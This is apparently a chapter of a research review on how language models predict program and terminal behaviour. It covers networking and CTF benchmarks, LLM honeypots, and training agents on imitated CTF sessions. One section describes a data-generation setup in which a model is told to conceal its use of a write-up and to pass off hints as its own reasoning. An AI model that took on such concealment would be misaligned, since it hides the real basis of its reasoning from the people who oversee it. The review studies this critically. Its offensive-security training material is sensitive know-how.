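### Reading a network

A model can also fail to use local state that it has been given. Donadel, Marchiori and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Understand Computer Networks?* by putting a complete description of a network into the prompt as structured text. The smallest of their three networks had a client and a web server, the next had three routers joined by five subnetworks (groups of addresses that can reach each other directly), and the largest had 12 devices and 15 subnetworks. The networks came from published teaching exercises, but the researchers changed some addresses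 and links so that a model couldn't rely on having seen them. They asked 13 kinds of question, ten times each, and doctoral students graded the answers.

The best system, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, averaged 7.9 out of 10. It scored 8.9 on the smallest network and 6.9 on the largest. Llama 2, which the researchers ran on their own computer, averaged 3.7.

Bing Copilot and GitHub Copilot each gave the correct number of devices in the largest network all ten times, but gave the wrong total number of addresses for those devices all ten times. The description listed every address, so the models had the information they needed but failed to count correctly. No system could reliably draw the largest network either. Bing Copilot usually used an image generator, which produced artistic pictures of networks that didn't resemble the one in the prompt.

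GitHub Copilot sometimes replied with a short program to work out the answer, so the researchers had to add "without writing any code" to get a number. That instruction is fair in a closed-book test, but outside one the program would have been the better answer, provided it was correct and someone ran it, because ordinary software can easily count the entries in a list.

The systems Donadel and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their failures at counting are weak evidence about current models. CSEBenchmark, whose results are somewhat later, includes 1,065 networking questions. These were among its easier ones, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters had the highest score on them, 92.58 percent. But only 13 percent of the networking questions are procedural, compared with 72 percent of the whole test. Most are about how protocols and other parts of a network work, which is the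 kind of knowledge models are best at.

Neither test requires a model to write a working router configuration or repair a faulty one. A configuration's syntax must be as exact as a command's, and a fault may be visible only when the settings of several devices are read together. A person who knows how a routing protocol works can still miss that two routers have different values for the same setting. A score of 92 percent on networking questions therefore doesn't show how well a model would do at either task.

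### Memorized answers and model graders

The write-ups behind CTFKnow are public, and some of them may have been in the training data of the models tested. This is not a problem if the aim is to measure how much a model retains of what it has read. But a correct answer recalled from a write-up doesn't show whether the model could use the same method in a situation nobody has written about.

Memorization can be a serious problem when the answer is a fixed string. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that ran the same agent on an old set of capture-the-flag tasks and in live competitions, whose answers could not have been in its training data. The study found 71 cases in which an agent had produced the flag from memory instead of solving the task. Without those cases, the average success rate was much lower, but the survey is inconsistent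 about the size of the drop, giving it as 29 percent in one place and 29 percentage points in another.

Language models also wrote most of the questions. For CSEBenchmark, people with security expertise answered each of 11,468 generated questions without seeing the source material, and found problems in 1,726 of them (15 percent). In 384 cases, the answer marked correct was wrong. Ji and colleagues checked 323 of their finished questions against the write-ups and found slight errors in only two. Their questions had already been filtered twice, so the lower error rate is partly due to better questions. But someone checking a question against its source can miss that it has two good answers, which someone answering without the source is more likely to notice.

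KaliBench started with less reliable data. Qwen3-Max generated the original requests and commands from each program's documentation, and a first inspection found invented or misspelled options in more than half of the commands. Li and colleagues removed faulty pairs through a second round of model checks, test runs in an isolated system, and finally human review. After they also removed near-duplicates, 8,504 of about 27,700 pairs remained for testing and training. The human reviewers concentrated on cases that the strongest model had failed, and found, for example, a reference command that listed the file names for dos2unix in the wrong order.

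Using models as graders adds more uncertainty. GPT-4 Turbo gave its own open answers in CTFKnow 51.90 percent, and a Qwen model gave the same answers 55.26 percent, so there is no sign that GPT-4 Turbo favored itself. But two graders can reach similar totals while disagreeing about many individual answers, and neither tried the answers on a real system. In CSEBenchmark, the grading model only had to identify which option each response chose, and a manual check found that it was right 92.47 percent of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, a model that knew every answer would have all 20 responses to a question marked correctly only about 21 percent of the time. GPT-4o's score was four times that, so the errors must be concentrated in certain models or questions, and the scores of those models may be too low.

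### Right answers and completed tasks

A survey by He and colleagues plots GPT-4o's 87.83 percent on CTFKnow's single-choice questions next to its 19.5 percent success rate on actual CTF tasks, which rises to 36.5 percent when the model is used with a system that retrieves written information. The survey cites the paper by Ji and colleagues for the task results, but its numbers differ from those in the paper.

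Ji and colleagues report that an existing agent solved 39 of 100 tasks in a collection called InterCode-CTF, and that their own agent, CTFAgent, solved 73. Dividing those counts by 200 instead of 100 gives exactly 19.5 and 36.5 percent. The survey elsewhere lists InterCode as having more than 200 tasks, which may be the source of the mistake. Ji and colleagues also used a second collection, of 200 tasks, but the existing agent solved only 4 percent of those and CTFAgent 9 percent. CTFAgent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, not GPT-4o, and had better tools as well as retrieved text.

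Even with the correct figure, the gap between 87.83 percent on the questions and 39 percent on the tasks is large, but it doesn't measure the difference between what a model knows and what it can do. The questions and the tasks come from different competitions, and solving a task takes many steps. The results on the InterCode-CTF tasks are a better indication. The existing agent found a valid approach in 48 of the 100 tasks and completed 39. By this count, 52 of its 61 failures came from not finding a valid approach, and 9 came from not carrying one out.

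The nine unfinished tasks are still informative because a closed-book test would have given credit for them. Ji and colleagues read the records of earlier agents and found many failures unrelated to security knowledge. Some agents wrote scripts that needed Python libraries the machine didn't have, then couldn't fix the installation errors. Others had everything installed but couldn't debug their own scripts. In one task, the agent correctly worked out that it had to factor a large number into primes. It could have looked up the factors in an online database, but it tried one algorithm after another until it ran out of time.

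A closed-book score also counts all wrong answers equally. If a user misspells an option for dos2unix, the program normally rejects it with an error message, and the user can look up the right spelling. If the user swaps the file names and both files exist, the program overwrites the original. KaliBench counts both mistakes as incorrect.

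## Tests of predicting what a system will do

A program's manual explains what its options do, but it can't list the output for every possible input. To predict the output for a new input, a model has to apply what it knows to that case. Prediction is a stronger test than recall because the right answer may not be written down anywhere. It is also simpler to grade, since researchers can run the program and compare its output with the model's answer.

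CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, set the pattern for such tests. A model receives a Python function and must either predict the output for a given input or find an input that would produce a given output. The benchmark's 800 functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, so *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer programs and longer runs. The paper tested general models, not ones trained on records of running programs, such as Meta's Code World Model.

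### Predicting the output of a program

The benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs solve programming-contest problems, and the rest are 30 textbook algorithms and one library routine. For each case, a model answers four questions closed-book. Two ask for the program's final output, one for an input that leads to a short run and one for an input that leads to a longer run. The other two ask for the program's state (the values of a few chosen variables) during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and one just after the loop ends.

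One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones from left to right. It keeps two counts, $a$ and $b$, and a running total, all starting at 0. When it reads a 0, the new $a$ is 1 and the new $b$ is the old $a$ plus the old $b$. When it reads a 1, the new $a$ is the old $b$ and the new $b$ is the old $a$ plus 1. In both cases, it then adds the new $b$ to the total. The short input is 00110.

| Character read | $a$ | $b$ | Total |
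|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. When given the long input, which is "01" repeated 501 times, it prints 251,502. Each step is no harder than before, but a model that works through the loop has to track three numbers through 1,002 updates, and one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong.

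After $n$ repetitions of "01" the total is $n(n+1)$, so a model that uses this formula can skip the loop and calculate $501 \times 502 = 251{,}502$. The formula is less convenient for the question about the middle of the loop, which asks for the state after 501 characters, or 250 repetitions and one extra 0. The repetitions give $250 \times 251 = 62{,}750$, and the extra 0 adds 500, so the total is 63,250. A model that stops one character too late would answer 63,252.

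Chen and colleagues tested four models in seven settings. They ran GLM-5.3 only with reasoning set to high, and the other three with reasoning set to high and with it off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" meant the lowest level its provider offers. The percentages below count missing answers as wrong.

| | Short run, final output | Long run, final output | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
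| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning makes the largest difference, which is consistent with the limit on how much a model can compute in a single pass. The comparison is approximate because "high" and "off" mean different things at different providers, and nobody outside them knows how much computation each setting used.

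The scores of the four models with high reasoning span 11 points on short runs but 49 points on the state inside the loop. A test of only short runs would have missed most of this difference.

Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the drop in accuracy from short to long runs to length alone, because a different input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer. They compared 2,397 pairs of answers in which the same model, in the same setting, predicted the output of the same Python program for a short run and a long one. In 528 pairs the model was right only on the short run, and in 147 it was right only on the long one. They collected only one answer to each question, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

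A longer run can't explain the lower scores on state either, since the state questions use the same input as the long run. In the counting example, the state after the loop contains the number the program prints, along with two other values that are both 2. But errors could come from having to get all the values right, put them in a prescribed format, or read a version of the program with extra lines that mark the stopping point.

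Models did worst on the library routine, which comes from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing graphs (sets of points joined by links). The routine looks for the lowest-cost way to send a flow through a graph, and the benchmark runs it on 30 graphs. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, none of them about state. In the other six settings, every answer was wrong. Grading was stricter for this routine than elsewhere, but ignoring stray spaces at the ends of answers would have added only five correct answers across all settings. This routine is the only library code in the benchmark and can't represent library code in general, but nothing in the results on contest programs suggested such a failure.

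In a small side experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether hints would help GPT-5.6 Sol with 12 difficult programs. Each hint was a true statement about how the program behaves, such as a formula linking one step of the loop to the next. Over three attempts per program, the model gave 24 correct answers out of 36 without the hints and 26 with them. When they repeated the comparison and asked the model to show its reasoning, it gave 24 correct answers either way. In some answers, the model stated the formula correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or misread the input.

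### Programs with unfamiliar rules

A model can also predict correctly because most programs resemble others in its training text. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested this by changing a programming language's rules. They gave models a program in a small language similar to C, along with the language's full rules, and asked whether the program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. For example, one program computes a square root correctly, while a faulty version sets a variable to zero and then divides by it.

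In one version of the test, Marinov and colleagues swapped the meanings of symbols, so that a plus sign stood for subtraction. In another, they replaced the usual symbols with ones that have no established meaning in programming. The prompt explained the new rules each time. The models, which were open models designed for code or reasoning, did especially poorly on both versions. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what they had learned in training instead of applying the rules they were given. That explanation fits the swapped symbols best. The new symbols had no established meaning to mislead the models, so the poor results on them suggest that the models also had trouble applying written rules when what they had learned in training could not help.

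Administrators also change rules. For example, someone may have redefined the delete command on one machine so that it moves files to a trash folder. A model that predicts the files will be deleted as usual would be wrong about that machine, even if the redefinition were in its prompt.

### Imitating a terminal

A terminal's output is harder to predict than a self-contained program's, because it depends on local state that the prompt may not describe. Much of the evidence comes from research on honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do. Real systems make convincing honeypots but are risky to operate, and intruders can easily recognize the safer scripted imitations. Since late 2022, researchers have tried using a language model to write the replies, so that an intruder's commands never run.

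*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and the ways to measure how faithful the imitations are. Some researchers ask people whether a reply is convincing. Others compare the model's text with the output of a real machine, or replay a recorded session and count how many commands the imitation handles before it fails. They also measure delays, since a real machine answers some commands instantly and others more slowly.

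In a study by Weber and colleagues, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 replies from GPT-3.5 and found 52 percent convincing. That model is several generations old, so the percentage matters less than the types of error. In a separate study, Guan and colleagues list four: unrecognized commands, incorrect formatting, implausible or incorrect results, and contradictions of earlier output in the same session. Long commands, chains of commands, and programs that keep redrawing the screen, such as a text editor or a live list of running processes, caused particular trouble.

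Better prediction would not fix every problem. According to Bridges and colleagues, a model can output a message that a download succeeded when no data has crossed the network and no file exists. One team also found that its model replied too slowly at some times and too quickly at others.

Imitating a system in a honeypot is also less demanding than predicting what a particular machine would do. An intruder who asks for a list of files doesn't know which files should be there, so any plausible list will work. The administrator of the machine being imitated would see at once that the list was invented. Studies that ask strangers whether a reply is convincing therefore measure the model's general knowledge of how systems behave, and provide little evidence about whether the reply is true of any real system.

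### Comparing replies with real output

Comparing the text with real output is a stricter method. A common measure is edit similarity. If $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the predicted text into the real one, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts, the score is

$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(m, n)}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1. The measure treats all characters alike, which is an obvious weakness. If the real output is "The database is inactive" and the model predicts "The database is active", the score is $1 - 2/24$, or about 0.92, although the prediction is wrong about the only thing the user wanted to know.

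Thresholds for success can be just as lenient. In *LLMHoney*, Malhotra (2025) compared 13 models' replies to 138 Linux commands with the output of a real shell. A reply counted as a success if either of two similarity scores was above 0.4. Even the worst model averaged 0.45 on one of the scores, so the threshold can't have excluded much. Most of the models were small. The best ones, two versions of Google's Gemini, got less than half of the words and symbols right.

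Training on records of a particular machine greatly improves a model's predictions of that machine's output. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, trained five small models, with roughly 60 million to 600 million parameters, on a million commands and outputs from one simulated computer. On 1,000 test commands from the same computer, average edit similarity was 0.789. GPT-4o-mini, which received only a description of the computer in its prompt, scored 0.488, and Cowrie, a well-known scripted honeypot, scored 0.354. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and was not trained on the computer's records, so the comparison between models is hardly fair, but it does suggest how much the records help.

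Ragsdale and Boppana's main idea was to separate the fixed part of an output from the part that varies. From 18.7 million outputs recorded on other systems, they extracted templates, pieces of text that recur whenever a certain kind of command runs. For a command that reports a file's size, the template might be "size=" followed by a line break, and the model only has to fill in "128". A separate classifier picks the template from the command alone. Adding these templates raised the average score from 0.789 to 0.808, and to 0.824 when the researchers used the real output to pick the best template.

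The templates correspond roughly to general knowledge, because they come from other systems and still apply to the new one. The gaps contain most of the local state, along with some fixed wording missing from the templates. An error in "128" is easy to miss in a score for the whole response, because the model gets credit for copying "size=". When the gaps were scored separately, edit similarity with the best template fell from 0.86 for gaps totaling 16 characters or fewer to 0.51 for gaps totaling more than 256.

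These scores are for single commands. Ragsdale and Boppana did not test whether a file that one command creates shows up when a later command lists the directory.

### Consistent and wrong

A simulation of a longer session has to keep track of such changes. Deleting a file usually prints nothing, but a later attempt to open it should produce an error. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, tested longer sessions by having an agent act in an environment whose responses a second language model generated. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment to see whether they still worked.

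The main test used ALFWorld, a text game in which a player moves around a house, picks things up and puts them where the task requires. The agent solved 93 percent of 100 tasks when it played the real game. When an ordinary prompted model simulated the game, the agent solved 97 percent, but only 3 percent of the action sequences from these simulated games succeeded in the real one.

In one case, the agent tried to place a box of tissues with a "put" command, which the game does not support. The real game would have left the box in the player's hands, but the simulation reported that the box was in its place and kept it there in every later reply. The agent therefore finished the task in a simulated house that did not match the real one.

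The same thing could happen with a simulated server. Suppose an agent tries to restart a service called `postgresql`, but on the real server the service's name includes a version number. The real server would return an error saying that no such service exists. The simulation prints nothing, as a successful restart normally would. It then reports that the service is running when the agent checks the status, and accepts a connection when the agent tests one. These replies all agree with each other, so a consistency check would miss the mistake. Finding it requires a comparison with the real server.

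The 3 percent figure measures the simulation, not the agent, which did well in the real game because it saw error messages and could correct itself. A replay follows a fixed list of actions, so one invalid command can ruin an otherwise sensible plan. Most ALFWorld tasks also involve placing an object, so a simulation that wrongly accepts "put" could fail nearly all of them because it lacks one fact about the game's commands, even if it is right about much else. The drop was smaller in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, where the agent solved 92.5 percent of 40 tasks in the simulation and 45 percent of the sequences worked on replay.

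Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, does much better. It turns recorded sessions into a reference work called a worldbook, which contains the available actions, the rules the system has inferred, and examples of real responses. The model simulating the environment consults the worldbook and keeps a separate record of what has changed in the current session. With a worldbook made from 40 successful ALFWorld games, 85 percent of the action sequences worked on replay. The agent's success inside the simulation fell to 88 percent because the simulation now rejected commands that the real game would also reject. In SciWorld, replay success rose to 60 percent.

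### Predicting the next terminal screen

For terminals, Long and colleagues used a test without replay. They took 354 records from the benchmark that accompanies *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Each record contains a real session up to some point and the next keystrokes, and the model has to predict what the screen will show. Another model, GPT-5.2, grades the prediction against the real screen on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The score is the average of these five grades, from 0 to 100.

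| | Prompt only | With Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, overall | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, factual accuracy | 41.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, consistency | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, overall | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, factual accuracy | 44.9 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, consistency | 66.7 | 68.9 |

Here too, the predictions were more consistent than accurate. But the terminal scores can't be compared with the replay rates from the games, because a language model assigns them and a grade of 50 for factual accuracy doesn't mean that half the predictions were right. The terminal test is also easier in one respect, because every prediction starts from a real session. In the simulated house, a false reply becomes part of the history for the next prediction.

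The worldbook for terminals came from 20 recorded sessions and includes examples of real output and inferred rules. Adding the examples to a basic description of the environment raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 2.5 points, while adding only the rules had no clear effect.

The worldbook helped more when it included a session from the same task, as it did for 42 of the 354 predictions. On those 42, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 18 points compared with the same software without a worldbook. On the other 312, it raised the score by less than 4 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained about 13 points on the 42 and 0.6 points on the rest, and the 0.6-point gain was too close to zero to count as an improvement. A session from the same task presumably shows files and settings that the model would otherwise have to invent.

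## Experiments in learning to act from written accounts

Training a model on written accounts and then testing it on a real machine shows more directly what such accounts can teach. *Cyber-Zero* comes close to this. It turned its 6,188 write-ups into practice sessions without running any of the tasks, trained models on the sessions, and then tested the models on other CTF tasks in real terminals. It avoided running the original tasks because competition systems are often short-lived or restricted, so a write-up may be all that remains of a task.

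### Two models and no machine

One language model played the person solving the task, and another played the terminal. The first model wrote out its reasoning and gave one command at a time. The second replied with the text a Linux computer might have returned, and the first continued from there.

The terminal model had the write-up, including the solution, in its prompt. It was instructed to imitate a Linux machine closely, with the usual error messages for missing files, faulty scripts and refused connections. It was not allowed to give the player the flag, but it had to offer a hint when the player was stuck or making mistakes. The player then had to present the hint as its own idea.

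The player's instructions called for a realistic session rather than an efficient one. The player had to look through the files before trying anything, take at least ten steps, and make some mistakes on purpose. It also had to use the write-up as guidance without ever mentioning it, and pretend not to know the task. Some of the exploration in these sessions was therefore staged. The staging restored the kind of dead ends that write-ups tend to leave out, though not necessarily the ones a person would have run into.

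### What the imitated terminal got wrong

No machine was involved, so nothing checked the terminal model's replies. In an example cryptography session in *Cyber-Zero*, the terminal lists one file's size as 785 bytes. When the player opens that file, it contains 14 numbers with well over 1,000 digits in total. Each digit takes a byte, so the listed size and the contents can't both be right.

There seems to be a more serious error later in the session. The task comes with a program that combines two pairs of numbers, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, into

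$$(x_1x_2 + Dy_1y_2,\;\; x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + 2y_1y_2),$$

where $D$ is 13,337 and both results are reduced modulo a large prime. According to the paper's summary, the player guessed that this amounts to multiplying expressions of the form $x + ya$, where $a^2 = D$, and confirmed the guess by testing several examples. But the guess is wrong, because it leaves out the term $2y_1y_2$. The program combines the pair (0, 1) with itself to give (13,337, 2), while the player's version gives (13,337, 0). The correct rule is $a^2 = 2a + D$. If the summary describes the session accurately, the imitated terminal confirmed something that a real one would have refuted on the first serious test.

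The player still finished the task and submitted the flag. Similarly, Long and colleagues' agent "placed" a box in a simulated house with a command that the real game rejects. But here the researchers then tested the trained models on real systems, so such errors could not inflate the final scores.

### Results on real systems

The researchers trained six models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 9,464 of the imitated sessions. They tested the models on InterCode-CTF (high-school-level tasks), NYU CTF Bench (university-level tasks) and Cybench (tasks from professional competitions). The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved across all three benchmarks.

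| | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2 | 27.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.9 | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 |

Every model improved. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the change is more interesting than the level.

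The three benchmarks have 323 tasks in total, not counting broken ones. Qwen3-32B solved about 71 before the training and 108 after it. Most of those 108 were easy tasks. The trained model solved 75 of the 91 high-school tasks, 26 of the 192 university tasks and 7 of the 40 professional ones.

Part of the improvement came from agents getting stuck less often, which has little to do with security. The researchers counted an agent as stuck when it repeated the same action three times in a row. After training, the share of attempts in which Qwen3-8B got stuck fell from 46.4 to 19.2 percent, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 17.4 to 7.4 percent. An agent that tries something else after an error will solve more tasks even if it has learned nothing new about the systems it is working on.

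The researchers also tested whether the back-and-forth between two models mattered. For comparison, they generated sessions in which one model wrote both the commands and the terminal's replies in a single pass. These sessions were shorter and had fewer errors. The results for Qwen3-14B on InterCode-CTF were as follows.

| | Tasks solved | Attempts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.4% | 11.1% |
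| Trained on single-pass sessions | 34.1% | 54.9% |
| Trained on two-model sessions | 73.6% | 7.8% |

Training on the smoother, single-pass sessions cut the number of tasks Qwen3-14B solved across all three benchmarks from 65 to 38, while training on the two-model sessions raised it to 94. Both kinds of session started from public accounts of solved tasks, so access to the solutions can't explain the difference. The single-pass sessions probably hurt because they showed the model almost nothing about what to do after a command fails, which happens often in a real terminal. The two kinds of session also differed in length, which may explain part of the difference.

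Training on a wider range of tasks helped, and so did training on more sessions per task. After training on only a tenth of the tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 58.2 percent on InterCode-CTF, slightly worse than before training. It solved 9.9 percent of the NYU tasks (19) after training on three sessions per task, but 5.7 percent (about 11) after training on one.

Training on one kind of computer work does not always carry over to another. *Cyber-Zero* also tested SWE-agent-LM, two models that other researchers had trained for software engineering tasks. The smaller model solved none of the CTF tasks, apparently because it could no longer follow the instructions properly. On all three benchmarks, the larger model did worse than the general model it was built from.

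### How much of this came from the write-ups

The results show that training on sessions made from written accounts can make an agent better at using a real terminal, even when some of the terminal output in those sessions is false. Qwen3-32B could already solve 71 tasks with a terminal before this training, so the results don't show that a model can learn to act from text alone.

The tests also gave the models real tools. A trained model could run a command, read the error message and correct itself, up to 40 times per task. This may explain why false replies in the training sessions did so little damage. If a model learns from those sessions to inspect a file before guessing at its contents, the habit is useful even if the practice file was invented, because the real terminal will show the file's real contents.

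The hints are harder to assess. They kept the player on a path to the flag, which presumably produced better examples. But the player had to present each hint as its own reasoning, so a model trained on the sessions could learn to change its mind without evidence.

The models that played the two parts in the sessions also used their own knowledge to fill in whatever the write-ups left out. A write-up might say only that its author decoded a file, while the session has to include a specific command, its output and perhaps a failed first attempt. Some of what the trained models learned may have come from these other models, and the experiment doesn't separate that from what came from the write-ups.

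### Two figures for the same gain

The current text of *Cyber-Zero* reports a gain of up to 11.4 points, but its conference abstract gives 13.1. The difference seems to come from the starting score. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, a second paper by the same five researchers (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists Qwen3-32B at 20.3 percent before training instead of 22.0. Subtracting 20.3 from the score after training, 33.4 percent, gives 13.1.

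The second paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, has the same discrepancy. The claimed gain is up to 9.9 points in one version of its abstract and up to 11.6 in the conference version. The two starting scores account for all four numbers in the two papers.

| | Score after training | Gain from 22.0 | Gain from 20.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero, 32B | 33.4 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
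| CTF-Dojo, 32B | 31.9 | 9.9 | 11.6 |

The two starting scores may differ because the researchers ran the test differently. For the 22.0, the model attempted each task once and always chose the most probable token. The second paper describes three attempts per task with some randomness. Either starting score is defensible, but a comparison of the two methods has to use the same one for both. Comparing the reported gains of 11.4 and 11.6 would make CTF-Dojo look slightly better, even though its model scored 1.5 points lower.

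### Practice on real machines

CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 CTF tasks that run in containers, isolated software environments that behave much like separate computers. The tasks come from a public archive kept by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. A language model wrote the files needed to set up each container, and 650 of the 658 tasks passed automatic checks in all three trials.

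Zhuo and colleagues then had two larger models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the tasks. The models ran real commands and got real output. The researchers kept only attempts that ended with the correct flag, and at most two per task so that easy tasks wouldn't dominate. They also dropped attempts that were too long to train on. This left 486 attempts from 274 tasks.

CTF-Dojo also used written accounts. The researchers matched write-ups to 150 of the tasks, removed the flags, and put the write-ups in the models' prompts as hints. In a test with several models, the hints raised the average number of solved tasks from 168 to 217. The researchers removed the write-ups from the sessions before training, and checked a fifth of the sessions by hand for reasoning that repeated them. Written accounts therefore still contributed to the training in CTF-Dojo, and they were not the only source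 of learning in *Cyber-Zero*.

The researchers varied the containers between attempts, with changes such as new port numbers, different file locations and added irrelevant code. With four attempts per task, DeepSeek solved 217 tasks in the varied containers and 156 in fixed ones. The researchers interpret this mainly as a sign that variety encourages exploration, but they also note that a new configuration can avoid a setup error that would have made a task unsolvable on every attempt. Some of the extra tasks may have been solved for that reason.

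### Comparing 486 sessions with 9,464

*CTF-Dojo* reached nearly the same score as *Cyber-Zero* with about a twentieth as many sessions. The two studies trained the same Qwen3 models, used the same scaffold and tested on the same benchmarks, but too much else differs for that ratio to be good evidence that one session on a real machine is as useful for training as twenty imagined ones.

The most important difference is that CTF-Dojo kept only successful sessions. It ended up with 486, whereas six attempts at each of 658 tasks by DeepSeek alone would come to 3,948. The imagined sessions could not be filtered in the same way, because an imitated terminal can't establish that a solution works. CTF-Dojo's sessions therefore had both correct output and successful solutions, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made them more useful.

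The tasks differ as well. A model can only produce a successful session for a task it can solve, at least with a hint, and the two models solved 274 of the 658. They did worst on tasks that involved taking over a compiled program, where DeepSeek solved 13.5 percent even with hints. An imitated terminal that works from a write-up can supply a session for any task a person has solved and described. *Cyber-Zero* had write-ups for 4,610 tasks and so could include tasks its models couldn't solve, an advantage of written accounts that a count of sessions doesn't reflect.

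One result from *Cyber-Zero* allows a rough comparison at a similar size. After training on sessions from a tenth of its tasks, perhaps 950 sessions, Qwen3-14B solved 53 of the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks, two fewer than before training. After training on CTF-Dojo's 486 sessions, it solved 65. Real, successful sessions do seem to be more useful for training, session for session, though selection could still account for much of the difference.

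With their full collections, the two methods perform similarly. The best *Cyber-Zero* model solved about 108 of the 323 tasks and the best CTF-Dojo model about 103, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhuo and colleagues describe training signals from real execution as "pivotal" for strong agents. That is hard to accept, because the highest-scoring open model in their own table trained without any execution. The results support a more modest claim, that real execution greatly reduces the amount of training data needed.

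KaliBench shows another way that execution can influence training data unnoticed. Li and colleagues trained some of the models in their study on plain-English requests paired with commands, and the models ran nothing during training. But the researchers had used test runs to remove faulty commands from the training data. The skill was also narrower than in the CTF studies, because writing one correct command does not involve reading its output and deciding what to do next.

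### Learning from records of execution

Text can also record exactly what a machine did. The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, on a very large number of such records. The team argued that a programmer has to understand both how code looks and what it does when it runs, and that ordinary training on source code mostly teaches how it looks.

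Much of the data consists of execution traces, which give the values of a program's variables before and after each line runs, much like the table that followed the string 00110 through its loop. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with solutions to contest problems and the tests of real software projects. They also had another model retell many of the traces in ordinary English, and discarded any retelling whose final output didn't match the real run, a check that the imitated terminal lacked.

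A second part of the data came from an agent working on software projects in containers. It tried to fix reported bugs and bugs the team had introduced by, for example, swapping two variables. The team kept 3 million of these sessions, whether or not the agent succeeded, because they wanted the model to learn how the environment responds, including to mistakes. In training, the model had to predict the environment's replies as well as the agent's commands, although the team left out a random half of the replies because they were repetitive.

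An ablation measured the effects of the execution traces on prediction and action separately. Adding the traces reportedly raised a model's accuracy at predicting program output from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real bugs in software projects, reportedly went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent, a difference of about one of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

If those figures are right, a model can become much better at predicting what programs do without becoming better at repairing them. This is plausible, because following a few lines of code exactly is only a small part of fixing a bug in a large project. An agent also has to find the right file among thousands, work out what the code was supposed to do, and make a change that doesn't break anything else. An agent with a terminal also has little need to predict a program's output, because it can run the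 program and read the result.

According to *CWM*, the traces record local variables, which exist only inside one function, but leave out global variables and external side effects. External side effects are changes a program makes outside itself, such as writing a file, sending data over a network or stopping a service, and they are what an administrator cares about most. A model could therefore learn every trace perfectly and still have no practice in predicting whether a backup script will fill the disk.

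The finished model predicts 94.3 percent of outputs correctly on CRUXEval, and it solves 65.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified when it can produce several candidate fixes and submit the most promising one. But it had also trained on the 3 million agent sessions and gone through a long stage of reinforcement learning, so its success at fixing bugs is not evidence that the traces helped.

Qwen-AgentWorld also learned from records of real interaction. Its terminal sessions include the machines' actual output, which manuals and write-ups often leave out, so success with this kind of data is weak evidence of how much a model could learn from descriptions.

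Prediction should be most useful to an agent when trying something out takes a lot of resources or can't be undone. SWE-bench Verified is a poor test of that, because a failed attempt on a copy of a software project wastes very little. An agent about to delete old backups from an office's database server needs prediction more, because if it runs the command to see what it does, the files will be gone.

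## Comparisons of the same model with and without tools

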